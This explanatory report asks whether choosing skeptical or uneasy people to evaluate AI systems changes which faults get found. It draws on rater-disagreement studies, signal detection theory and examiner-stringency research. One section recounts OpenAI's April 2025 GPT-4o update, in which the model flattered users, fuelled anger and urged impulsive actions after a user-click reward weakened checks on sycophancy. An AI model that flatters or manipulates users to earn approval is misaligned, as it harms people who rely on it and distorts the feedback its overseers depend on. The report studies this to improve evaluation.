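# Choosing skeptical or uneasy evaluators for AI systems, and whether it changes which problems are found

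## What does it mean to choose evaluators by disposition, and why consider it?

Evaluators are the people who try out an AI system before a company releases it, whether by scoring its answers, attacking it or simply using it. Their verdicts influence the decision to release the system and often its further training. Published accounts of how developers pick evaluators deal mostly with skill, productivity and background. Developers could also pick them for disposition, meaning a fairly stable tendency to trust, doubt or feel uneasy. For example, a developer might reserve places on a testing panel for people who distrust chatbots, on the theory that they will see faults that enthusiasts overlook, though they might just complain more.

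No study appears to have recruited AI evaluators by disposition and compared their findings with those of other evaluators. The evidence has to come from related research on why raters disagree, on error checking and lie detection, on auditing and inspection, and on organised attempts to break AI systems.

### Who judges a model before release

Paid raters, many of them hired through online platforms, compare or score answers that someone else supplies. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the usual way their judgments shape a chatbot's behaviour, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters rank several possible answers to a prompt. The developer combines the rankings where several raters judged the same answers, and uses them to build a reward model, a program that can score any answer. The developer then trains the chatbot further to favour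 answers that score well.

Developers have chosen evaluators in different ways. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies set their models' values, Anthropic's early work relied mainly on US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. The company kept the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement. In one group of its labellers, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and over 70% had an undergraduate or master's education, but these figures don't show whether they trusted AI. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI did nearly the opposite of recruiting dissenters. It applied a soft cut-off to candidates who agreed with its own researchers less than 75% of the time, as Coyne notes.

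Red teamers try to make a system misbehave, and they produce specific examples of failure. Expert testers are insiders who talk to a new model at length and report their impressions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes their work as "vibe checks", a human sanity check for problems that automated tests might miss. Users in A/B tests are customers who receive a new version while others keep the old one. They supply thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

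### Three kinds of evaluator

Choosing evaluators by disposition is different from choosing them by demographic group or expertise, though disposition and demographic group are easy to confuse. In a Pew Research Center survey of AI experts in the United States, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to affect the country positively over 20 years. A developer who recruited women from that sample to get pessimists would still pick an optimist about one time in three. Disposition also varies among people who know the field. In the same survey, six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business.

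An assigned role also differs from a disposition because it lasts only as long as the task. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that outside red teamers with early access to ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode said "thank you" to it more often and, when testing ended, "I'll miss you". Being assigned an adversarial role evidently did not make them feel adversarial toward it.

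Three kinds of evaluator matter most here. A skeptical evaluator starts the task expecting AI output to be unreliable, or wants proof before accepting it. An uneasy evaluator tends to be uncomfortable with machines that look or speak like people or seem to have feelings. A domain adversary knows a field and has reason to contest the system's use or claims in it, so this category depends on expertise and motive, not only temperament. All three contrast with a comfortable evaluator, who likes AI and has no particular discomfort with humanlike systems.

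Suppose a chatbot answers a tenant who has received an eviction notice with a fluent, kind reply that cites a statute and claims to share the tenant's distress. A comfortable evaluator may well give it a high score. A skeptical one looks up the statute and finds that it does not exist. An uneasy one worries that the claim of shared distress might lead a frightened person to rely on the program too much. A housing lawyer who opposes automated legal advice sees that the reply omits a filing deadline. Each of these critics could also object to a reply with nothing wrong in it, so a study has to measure how well evaluators distinguish flawed replies from sound ones (sensitivity) separately from how readily they object (criterion).

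Whether to choose skeptical or uneasy evaluators depends on what evaluators are for. Coyne distinguishes three views of a rater's role. On the "extension" view, raters stand in for the designers, who should hire people likely to judge as they would. On the "evidence" view, raters supply independent information, either about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or about what a community believes. On the "authority" view, raters have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the population, so they should be a random or representative sample.

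Recruiting skeptics makes no sense under extension unless the designers are skeptics themselves, and under authority it would bias the vote. It fits only the factual branch of the evidence view, and there it needs evidence that skeptics are better at finding what is wrong. Coyne recommends dividing what raters judge into parts and choosing a procedure for each. A developer following that advice could use a panel skewed toward skeptics to look for faults and a representative panel to decide how much the faults matter.

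### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

A well-documented case for taking an evaluator's unease seriously comes from OpenAI. In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, according to the longer account it published later.

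The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

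OpenAI's offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process. Some expert testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of those impressions alone. It chose to release the update, beginning the rollout on 24 April and finishing it the next day.

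The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that its testers "were picking up on a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". It committed to blocking future launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good.

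Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a software developer's commentary on OpenAI's account, judged that the company's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, was more sympathetic. Lambert argues that researchers make progress by raising measurable scores and, with something like hundreds of signals available, easily come to think the measurements are complete. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users in an A/B test do both, so the model was flattering the same people who voted on it, and adding more of them would not obviously have helped.

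Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describe a more specific warning. Users in the A/B test preferred the candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found it too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

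In both accounts, evaluators correctly reported that something was wrong and the company overruled them. This is a reason to take such reports seriously, but a much weaker reason to recruit skeptical or uneasy people. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers who had absorbed the Model Spec, a published document that sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the Model Behavior team had helped turn ChatGPT from a prudent robot into a warm, empathetic friend. These evaluators did not dislike friendly machines. They may have noticed the change because they knew the earlier versions and the written standard, in which case the episode is a reason to choose evaluators for their expertise.

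The testers may also have missed sycophancy in GG, the March version that OpenAI restored. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and neither account mentions a tester objecting to GG.

The larger gap is that no developer has published how often its testers say a model feels off and turn out to be wrong. Lambert remarks that weird models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to pin down what is off about them. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical people, and found that 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark results suggested. The survey did not establish whether the feeling or the benchmark was the better guide. The GPT-4o warning became public because the launch went badly, but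 nobody has a reason to write a post-mortem about a tester's misgivings when the model turns out fine. If testers voice misgivings before most launches, a developer can learn very little from one warning that proved correct.

### How far insiders differ from the public

Expert testers at AI companies come from a population that expects more of AI than the public does. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and US adults largely the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

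These gaps are in forecasts and may not carry over to judgments of a particular answer. According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of the survey, the 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public had similar views of what AI can do now. The public sample came from an opt-in online panel and was weighted to match the adult population, while the staff answers were unweighted.

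Pew's 2024 comparison comes closer to measuring disposition because it measured feelings. McClain and colleagues found that 47% of 1,013 AI experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of 5,410 US adults. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. By June 2026, 9% of the public were more excited and 52% were more concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026). The experts had written for or presented at AI conferences and chose to respond, so they do not represent the whole field or the staff who test products.

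The gap between experts and the public also depends on the worry. Similar shares of experts and the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% and 66%) and about biased decisions (55% each). But 57% of the public was highly concerned about AI weakening connections between people, compared with 37% of experts. If people are more alert to problems that concern them, which these surveys did not test, a panel of experts would be about as alert as the public to false statements but less alert to a chatbot that behaves too much like a friend.

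A/B tests do not fill that gap, because they include only people who already use the product and miss those who avoid AI, perhaps because they distrust it.

### Noticing, reporting and acting

A problem can go unaddressed because the evaluator does not notice it, notices it but does not report it in usable form, or reports it to people who do not act on it. The A/B users who liked HH seem either to have missed the flattery or to have noticed and enjoyed it. Faults in a model's manner are also hard to report. Lambert describes testers trying to talk themselves into believing that a model is either good or bad, and a tester doing this may decide there is nothing definite enough to write down. OpenAI's testers noticed the problem and reported it in usable form, but the people who received their reports did not act on them.

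A developer can fail to act on an evaluator's objection without deciding to reject it. When the developer reduces several raters' judgments to a majority verdict, a lone objection drops out of the result. Setting rules for handling such objections is a separate problem.

Choosing evaluators by disposition could change what they notice and how readily they report it. It does little to make a company act on those reports, since a company that launches despite the misgivings of its own model designers can also launch despite those of recruited skeptics. If a panel of skeptics files twice as many reports as other evaluators, the count alone doesn't show whether they noticed more problems or reported more of the ones they noticed.

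## How can a better detector be told from someone who objects more?

A count of an evaluator's reports does not separate real problems from sound outputs reported by mistake. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, accounts for these mistakes and measures sensitivity and criterion separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists applications including lie detection, jury decisions and factory inspection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying the theory to people who look for errors in AI outputs.

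### Hits, false alarms and two measures

The method needs outputs that the researcher already knows to be faulty or sound. Reporting a faulty output is a hit, letting it pass is a miss, and reporting a sound output is a false alarm. An evaluator's hit rate is the share of faulty outputs they report, and their false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs they report.

The theory assumes that each output gives the evaluator an impression, weak or strong, that something is wrong. Faulty outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap because some true answers sound dubious and some false ones sound fine. The evaluator reports whatever exceeds a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two ranges. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off:

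d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the evaluator cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones. A c of 0 means the cut-off is midway between the two averages. A negative c means the evaluator objects readily, and a positive c means the evaluator wants stronger evidence before objecting.

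Suppose three evaluators read the same 1,000 chatbot answers, 20 of which are faulty. Evaluator A reports 60% of the faulty answers and 10% of the sound ones. Since z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, A's d′ is 1.53 and A's c is 0.51.

| Evaluator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Faults found (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 12 | 98 |
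| B | 80% | 24.4% | 1.53 | −0.07 | 16 | 239 |
| C | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 16 | 98 |

C is better than A at telling faulty answers from sound ones, while B is no better than A and just objects more often. A developer who counted only the faults found would value B and C equally, because they find the same number. C's criterion is lower than A's, despite the same false-alarm rate, because c measures distance from the midpoint between the two ranges, which moves when the ranges move apart. Overall accuracy doesn't help either when faults are rare. Someone who approved all 1,000 answers would be right 98% of the time, compared with 89% for A.

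If skeptical evaluators are like B, a developer may not need to recruit them, because telling A to report anything doubtful might have the same effect. Stanislaw and Todorov cite an analysis in which instructions about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" changed jurors' willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

Suspicion can rise without any gain in detection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models approve or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models could always see a review that exposed the violation. The researchers varied how thoroughly each recommendation was said to have been checked. Together the models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations with or without such claims. But as the claims became more detailed, the most susceptible model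 went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%. It had almost no errors left to catch, so extra suspicion could do little except add wrong rejections. Two of the five models hardly changed.

Experiments on misinformation have found a similar pattern in people. According to *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, people who played a game meant to teach them to resist fake news became better at spotting it, but their distrust rose by about as much, and they did not become significantly better at telling true news from false. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) bases the finding in its title on tests of fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

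The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, is more encouraging. It cites a meta-analysis in which training people in advance improved their discernment overall, but warns that the mix of true and false items in a study can itself produce apparent skepticism. All these experiments made people or models more suspicious for a while. People who are skeptical by temperament may behave differently, perhaps because they have had years of practice at checking things.

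### When more objections are worth the cost

B finds four more faults than A but raises about 141 more false alarms, or 35 for each extra fault. Suppose the faults are dangerous drug doses and a pharmacist can dismiss a false alarm in one minute. The extra false alarms then take less than two and a half hours of the pharmacist's time, and the developer learns of four more answers that could have killed someone. If the faults are slightly condescending replies and each false alarm takes half an hour to settle, the developer spends about 70 hours to find four more minor faults.

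*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how to calculate the best criterion from how common faults are, how well the evaluator detects them and how bad each kind of mistake is. In this example, A's criterion is best for a person of that sensitivity if a missed fault is about 22 times as bad as a false alarm, and B's is best if it is about 55 times as bad. B's criterion is harder to justify when faults are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were faulty, B would find two more than A, for almost the same number of extra false alarms as before. The case for B therefore depends on faults being so severe that finding even a few justifies a lot of checking, and on each check taking little effort.

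A second reader can remove some of B's false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov describe how radiologists, after learning that colleagues classified the same X-rays differently, were told to go through all the images with a low criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion. A developer who used B for the first pass would give the second reader 255 answers to examine instead of 1,000. The second reader might also throw out some of B's hits.

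### The same total, but different faults

Disposition could also change which kinds of fault an evaluator finds without changing the total number found. Suppose that 10 of the 20 faulty answers contain false statements and the other 10 encourage a lonely user to depend on the chatbot. A skeptical evaluator catches eight of the false statements and four of the answers that encourage dependence, while an uneasy evaluator catches four and eight. If each also raises 98 false alarms, both have the same scores as A, and a researcher who looked only at d′ and c would conclude that disposition made no difference. But if evaluators miss faults independently, the skeptical and uneasy evaluators would together find 17 or 18 of the 20, compared with 16 for two skeptics.

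A high hit rate on one kind of fault can also mislead, because the evaluator may object to everything that resembles it. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) asked people to review a company's decisions about pay rises and flag any that might be biased. Participants flagged refusals more readily than awards. In the pilot study, they were also more inclined to flag decisions that fit the familiar picture of sex discrimination, by refusing a woman or favouring a man. These were mainly differences in criterion, so they increased false alarms as well as hits. An uneasy evaluator might likewise report every affectionate reply, manipulative or not, and testing for this requires including affectionate replies with nothing wrong in them.

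### When people disagree about what counts as a fault

Jakob and colleagues could count false alarms because they had defined a fair decision beforehand. An employee deserved a rise if the average of three performance scores was above 3.5. Participants had to infer this rule by predicting decisions until they got 18 of 20 consecutive predictions right, and then they reviewed 256 new cases. Langer and colleagues similarly point out that in AI oversight, signal detection theory is straightforward to apply to inaccurate outputs, but applying it to unfair ones requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first.

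Tone and manipulation are harder still, because no formula separates a kind reply from a manipulative one. A developer can write a standard, as OpenAI did when it discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, but d′ then measures how well evaluators apply that standard. If the standard allows a chatbot to say that it shares a tenant's distress, an uneasy evaluator's objection counts as a false alarm, even if the claim would mislead frightened people. A study built this way can't show whether uneasy evaluators notice problems the standard doesn't cover, which are arguably the problems a developer would most want them to find.

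Researchers can avoid part of this problem by writing several versions of the same reply, each more flattering than the last, and measuring whether evaluators notice the difference. They can do this without deciding how much warmth is acceptable. That decision partly belongs to the representative panel that Coyne's "authority" view calls for. An objection from a panel member counts as a vote on what is acceptable, so it can't be a false alarm.

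### Hawks and doves

Examiners who watch trainee doctors with patients have no answer key either. Medical educators have long called the strict ones hawks and the lenient ones doves. Low average marks don't prove that an examiner is strict, because that examiner may have seen weaker candidates.

McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency*, avoided this problem by using the clinical examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. Two examiners watched each encounter and marked it without conferring, so any difference between their marks came from the examiners. Examiners also changed partners, so the researchers could compare two who had never worked together if both had worked with the same third examiner. With enough of these links, they could place all 1,259 examiners on one scale from lenient to stringent.

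They used a many-facet Rasch model, which treats every mark as the result of several separate influences. In words, the equation is:

log-odds of reaching a given mark = candidate's ability − difficulty of the task − difficulty of that mark − examiner's stringency

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A computer program finds the values that best fit all 142,030 marks at once. Each candidate's estimated ability then accounts for how strict their examiners were, and each examiner's estimated stringency accounts for how strong their candidates were.

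Differences between candidates accounted for about 87% of the systematic variation in marks, differences between examiners for 12% and differences between tasks for 1%. A candidate with a 50% chance of passing a task under an average examiner would have about a 42% chance under an examiner one standard deviation stricter. Correcting for strictness would have changed a fail to a pass for 2.6% of all candidates and a pass to a fail for 1.5%. The follow-up study *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* points out that the effect was this small partly because ten examiners saw each candidate, which reduced the influence of any one strict examiner.

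Examiners can matter far more than this. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* describes a 2008 study of a communication-skills examination in which examiner stringency accounted for 44% of the variation in scores and student ability for only 10.3%. However, McManus and colleagues found examiners only slightly more variable on communication tasks than on clinical ones, so evaluators of a chatbot's tone may not differ as widely as the 2008 study suggests, even though communication is probably the medical skill closest to tone.

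Stringency was also fairly stable. Among examiners who had marked at least 200 candidates, estimates from two separate periods correlated at 0.60. For those who had marked fewer than 40, the correlation was only 0.13, so a researcher needs many judgments from someone before calling them a hawk. McManus and colleagues suspected that stringency was linked to personality but had no data to test this. They advised against telling hawks to be more lenient, because a steady bias is easier to correct statistically than a changing one. They also suggested pairing hawks with doves.

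Researchers have begun to use the same model on AI. *VetScore* (2026) used it on AI answers to veterinary questions to separate how harmful each claim could be from how strictly each annotator judged harm. The annotators disagreed a good deal, mostly because each used the scale differently but consistently.

The model has a serious weakness for evaluators chosen by disposition because it assumes that judges differ only in strictness. It can't show that someone like C is better at telling good work from bad. It also estimates quality entirely from the judges' own marks. If nearly everyone misses a fault, the model rates the output as sound, and the one skeptic who reported it looks severe or erratic. A Rasch analysis can show that skeptics are stricter than other evaluators, but a researcher needs outputs with known faults to show that they are right.

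The basic model also assumes that a judge is equally strict about everything. McManus and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could not detect an examiner who was hard on some kinds of candidate and easy on others. With enough overlapping judgments, researchers can add terms that measure this variation. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, added them for nine language models that answered ten questions about each social media comment. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model was significantly stricter or more lenient than its overall record predicted. The models tended to apply the general label "hate speech" readily but were slow to agree that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. The same method could show whether uneasy people are strict about everything or only about machines that act like friends.

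### What a fair test needs

A researcher should measure disposition before the task, because people who have just caught a chatbot in several errors will probably describe themselves as more skeptical. In an experiment that Kern and Kreuter report in *Bias in the Loop*, some participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week before they saw any of its suggestions. The researcher should also record expertise. Otherwise, if a group of skeptics happens to include more lawyers and finds more legal errors, the researcher might wrongly attribute the difference to skepticism.

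Everyone should judge the same items, presented in the same way, because changing the presentation was enough to shift the threshold in Chen and colleagues' experiment. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people using different forms of AI help can perform equally well while applying different thresholds.

The items should include seeded faults of several kinds, such as invented citations, missing warnings, flattery and false claims of feeling. They should also include sound items that resemble each kind of fault, such as unusual citations that are real. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, note that a person's score on practical tests depends heavily on which tasks they get, so one or two examples of each kind are too few. The 20 faults in the example above are also too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference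 between two people with hit rates of 60% and 80%, a researcher needs about 80 faulty outputs, though comparing groups of evaluators reduces the number that each person must judge.

At a realistic fault rate of 2%, a test needs 4,000 outputs to include 80 faulty ones. Making half the outputs faulty cuts the total to 160, but it would probably change how people judge. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans. In some of these, making targets rarer raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%, mainly because people began to demand more evidence before reporting a target. In several studies, this shift appeared only when people learned after each item whether they had been right. A test with many seeded faults can therefore give a reasonable estimate of d′, but its false-alarm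 rate may not hold in ordinary work. Every group should at least get the same proportion of faults and the same amount of feedback.

Evaluators should rate their confidence, not just answer yes or no. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d′ is independent of the criterion only if impressions of faulty and sound items both follow normal curves with the same spread. Researchers can test that assumption with confidence ratings but not with yes-or-no answers. The assumption matters most when one group objects much more than another, as skeptics presumably would.

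The results should list hits and false alarms separately for each kind of fault. Someone who doesn't know which evaluators are skeptics should recheck the false alarms, because ordinary chatbot answers that the researcher believed to be sound may contain real errors. An evaluator who finds one deserves credit for a hit.

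## Do raters with different backgrounds and beliefs flag different outputs?

Raters often disagree about whether an AI output is harmful. Researchers have compared raters by age, ethnicity, politics and moral belief, but rarely by trust in AI. Most of these studies don't plant known faults in the outputs, so they are better at showing that raters flag different outputs than at showing which raters are right.

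### Many people judging the same conversations

Researchers typically collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to compare groups of people. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 US raters judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. They also collected 60 to 70 judgments of each conversation in a larger set of 990, from raters in the United States and India who each judged only part of the set.

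Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. The researchers counted a rater as judging the reply unsafe if they answered "yes" to any question. They dropped 19 raters for low-quality work. The other 104 judged replies safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were unsure about the rest.

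*Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) describes a conversation in which the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Of 96 US raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but only 36% of the 25 White raters.

### What a multilevel model separates

Raw percentages like these can mislead, because some raters object more than others to everything and some conversations are worse than others. In a group of ten, one very strict person can make the whole group look strict. Homan and colleagues therefore used a multilevel model, which estimates all these influences together. In simplified form:

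tendency to call a reply unsafe = baseline + effects of the rater's groups + that rater's own tendency + that conversation's own tendency

The model estimates a rater's tendency from all of that person's ratings. It attributes a difference to a group only to the extent that its members' ratings tend in the same direction, given how much individuals vary. This is close to the Rasch model for strict and lenient raters ("hawks and doves"), with ethnicity, age, gender and education added. Like the Rasch model, it can't show whether the strict raters are right.

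Homan and colleagues fitted the model to 101,286 ratings from both DICES sets. Younger raters were more likely to call replies unsafe. Ethnicity had little clear effect alone, but it changed the effect of gender. For a reply that a man has a 33% chance of calling unsafe, the estimated chance for a woman of the same ethnicity is about 41% if both are White, 60% if South Asian and 15% if East Asian.

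These estimates are rough. Only 24 raters were East Asian, and the results don't quite rule out that gender had the same effect among South Asian raters as among White ones. Nearly all the South Asian raters lived in India, so that category mixes ethnicity with country. The least certain estimate is that Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school were 3.1 times as likely as White raters to report content as unsafe. With only ten Indigenous raters of any education level, the plausible range ran from 0.8 to 15.7.

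Real differences between groups can still account for little of the disagreement between individuals. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) fitted multilevel models to eight safety datasets, including the larger DICES set. Accounting for each rater's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity removed about 5% of the lasting variation between raters on average. Accounting for a rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values and history, also removed about 5%.

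If group membership explains 5% of the variance among raters, the standard deviation within groups is still about 97% of the overall standard deviation. A developer who recruits from a single demographic group would then get raters who differ from one another almost as much as the whole pool does.

### From background to belief

Beliefs can predict ratings much better than this. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), an early demonstration, reports two studies of toxic language in social media posts. In the larger one, 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five contained swearing, and five were harmless but written in African American English, a group of dialects that people and software often mistake for abuse.

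Participants then answered questions about their beliefs. One scale measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. Others covered free speech, the harm of hate speech, traditional values, "correct" English, empathy and altruism.

People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). People who thought hate speech was harmful rated them as more racist (0.53), as did more empathetic people, though the correlation was weaker (0.29). Black and White participants did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, although Black participants found them slightly more offensive.

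The link between raters' beliefs and their ratings varied with the type of post. People with racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the posts in African American English racist (0.09). Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did (−0.37) but the swearing as more offensive (0.17). A developer who replaced liberal raters with conservative ones would therefore get fewer flags on anti-Black posts and more on swearing. Strictness alone can't explain this, because stricter raters should object more to both.

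The second study was closer to ordinary rating work, with 571 posts, 173 raters and six ratings per post. Its associations were generally in the same direction as in the first study, though some were too weak to be statistically significant. Each belief was measured with a single question, which would tend to weaken the associations.

The larger study's results call for some caution because participants described their beliefs after rating the posts. Someone who has just called a racist joke harmless may answer later questions to match. The belief scale and the posts also deal with nearly the same subject, so it is not very surprising that people who deny racial inequality see little racism in a post complaining that there is no white history month. General distrust of AI is less closely related to any particular fault in a chatbot's answer, so it may predict ratings less well. Empathy, a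 more general trait than racist belief, predicted ratings of the posts only about half as strongly.

### How much do attitudes explain?

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of traits. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The researchers chose many borderline requests, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. They recorded each rater's scores on 21 psychological measures, including moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI, along with ten demographic characteristics.

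Together, these traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the statistical model allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while men and more educated people gave lower ones.

More liberal people also gave lower ratings, whereas liberals in Sap and colleagues' study objected more to anti-Black posts. A developer can't assume that a group strict about one kind of content will be strict about another.

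The percentages in these studies measure different things:

| Study | Predictor | Share explained | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Racist beliefs | 33% | Differences between people's average racism ratings of five anti-Black posts |
| Sap and colleagues | Political leaning | 19% | The same |
| Sap and colleagues | Gender | 3% | The same |
| Saakyan and colleagues | Age, gender, ethnicity | 5% | Lasting differences between raters |
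| Li and colleagues | Demographic and psychological traits | 2% | All variation in single ratings |
| Li and colleagues | The same traits and their combinations | 7% | The same |

The figures for Sap and colleagues are calculated from their correlations and effect sizes. Li and colleagues' figures are low partly because most of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between the requests, and raters' traits can't explain that variation. The fairest comparison is within Sap and colleagues' study, where raters' racist beliefs explained more than ten times as much variation as their gender did. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which moral values or a rater's individual habits predicted safety ratings better than demographics did.

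Li and colleagues' results suggest that ratings depend strongly on individual habits. They gave a language model, GPT-4.1, 100 of one person's ratings and had it predict that person's other 50. Its average error was about 20 points out of 100, compared with about 25 when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. Part of the improvement probably comes from the model learning how high each person tends to rate. Even so, a developer who wants to know how someone will judge new outputs may learn more from a trial batch of ratings than from a questionnaire.

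Only one of these analyses tested an attitude toward AI itself. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) used conversations that 1,394 people in 74 countries had with 21 language models. Participants said how important it was to them that an AI model reflect their values or cultural perspectives, then scored the models' replies on a 100-point slider. The researchers used software to estimate how far each reply showed qualities such as careful reasoning, compassion and curiosity (asking questions to understand the user better).

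Most people gave higher scores for reasoning. This link was weaker among those who wanted AI to reflect their values, by 0.29 compared with an overall link of 1.22. They also responded more favourably to curiosity than others did, by 0.22. The two groups did not clearly differ in how they scored compassion or respect.

This is fairly direct evidence that people with different attitudes toward AI can differ in what they reward as well as in how generously they score. But White participants rewarded reasoning more than other participants did by a similar amount, 0.31, so this attitude predicted the difference no better than a crude demographic division. Wanting AI to share one's values is also different from distrusting AI, since both enthusiasts and skeptics could want that.

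### Does a rater who flags more see more?

A rater who flags more outputs than others may see harms the others miss, apply a stricter standard to things everyone noticed, or answer carelessly.

Carelessness is the easiest to check for. Aroyo and colleagues used common checks, looking for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. A rater who sincerely objects to almost everything the chatbot does could fail the second check, so a developer who recruits skeptics might remove the most skeptical of them as unreliable. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

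Showing raters some items twice would help separate careless raters from sincere ones, because people who answer at random contradict themselves. Someone who clicks "unsafe" every time would still look consistent, so the test also needs some plainly harmless items. None of the studies described here appears to have used repeated items for this purpose.

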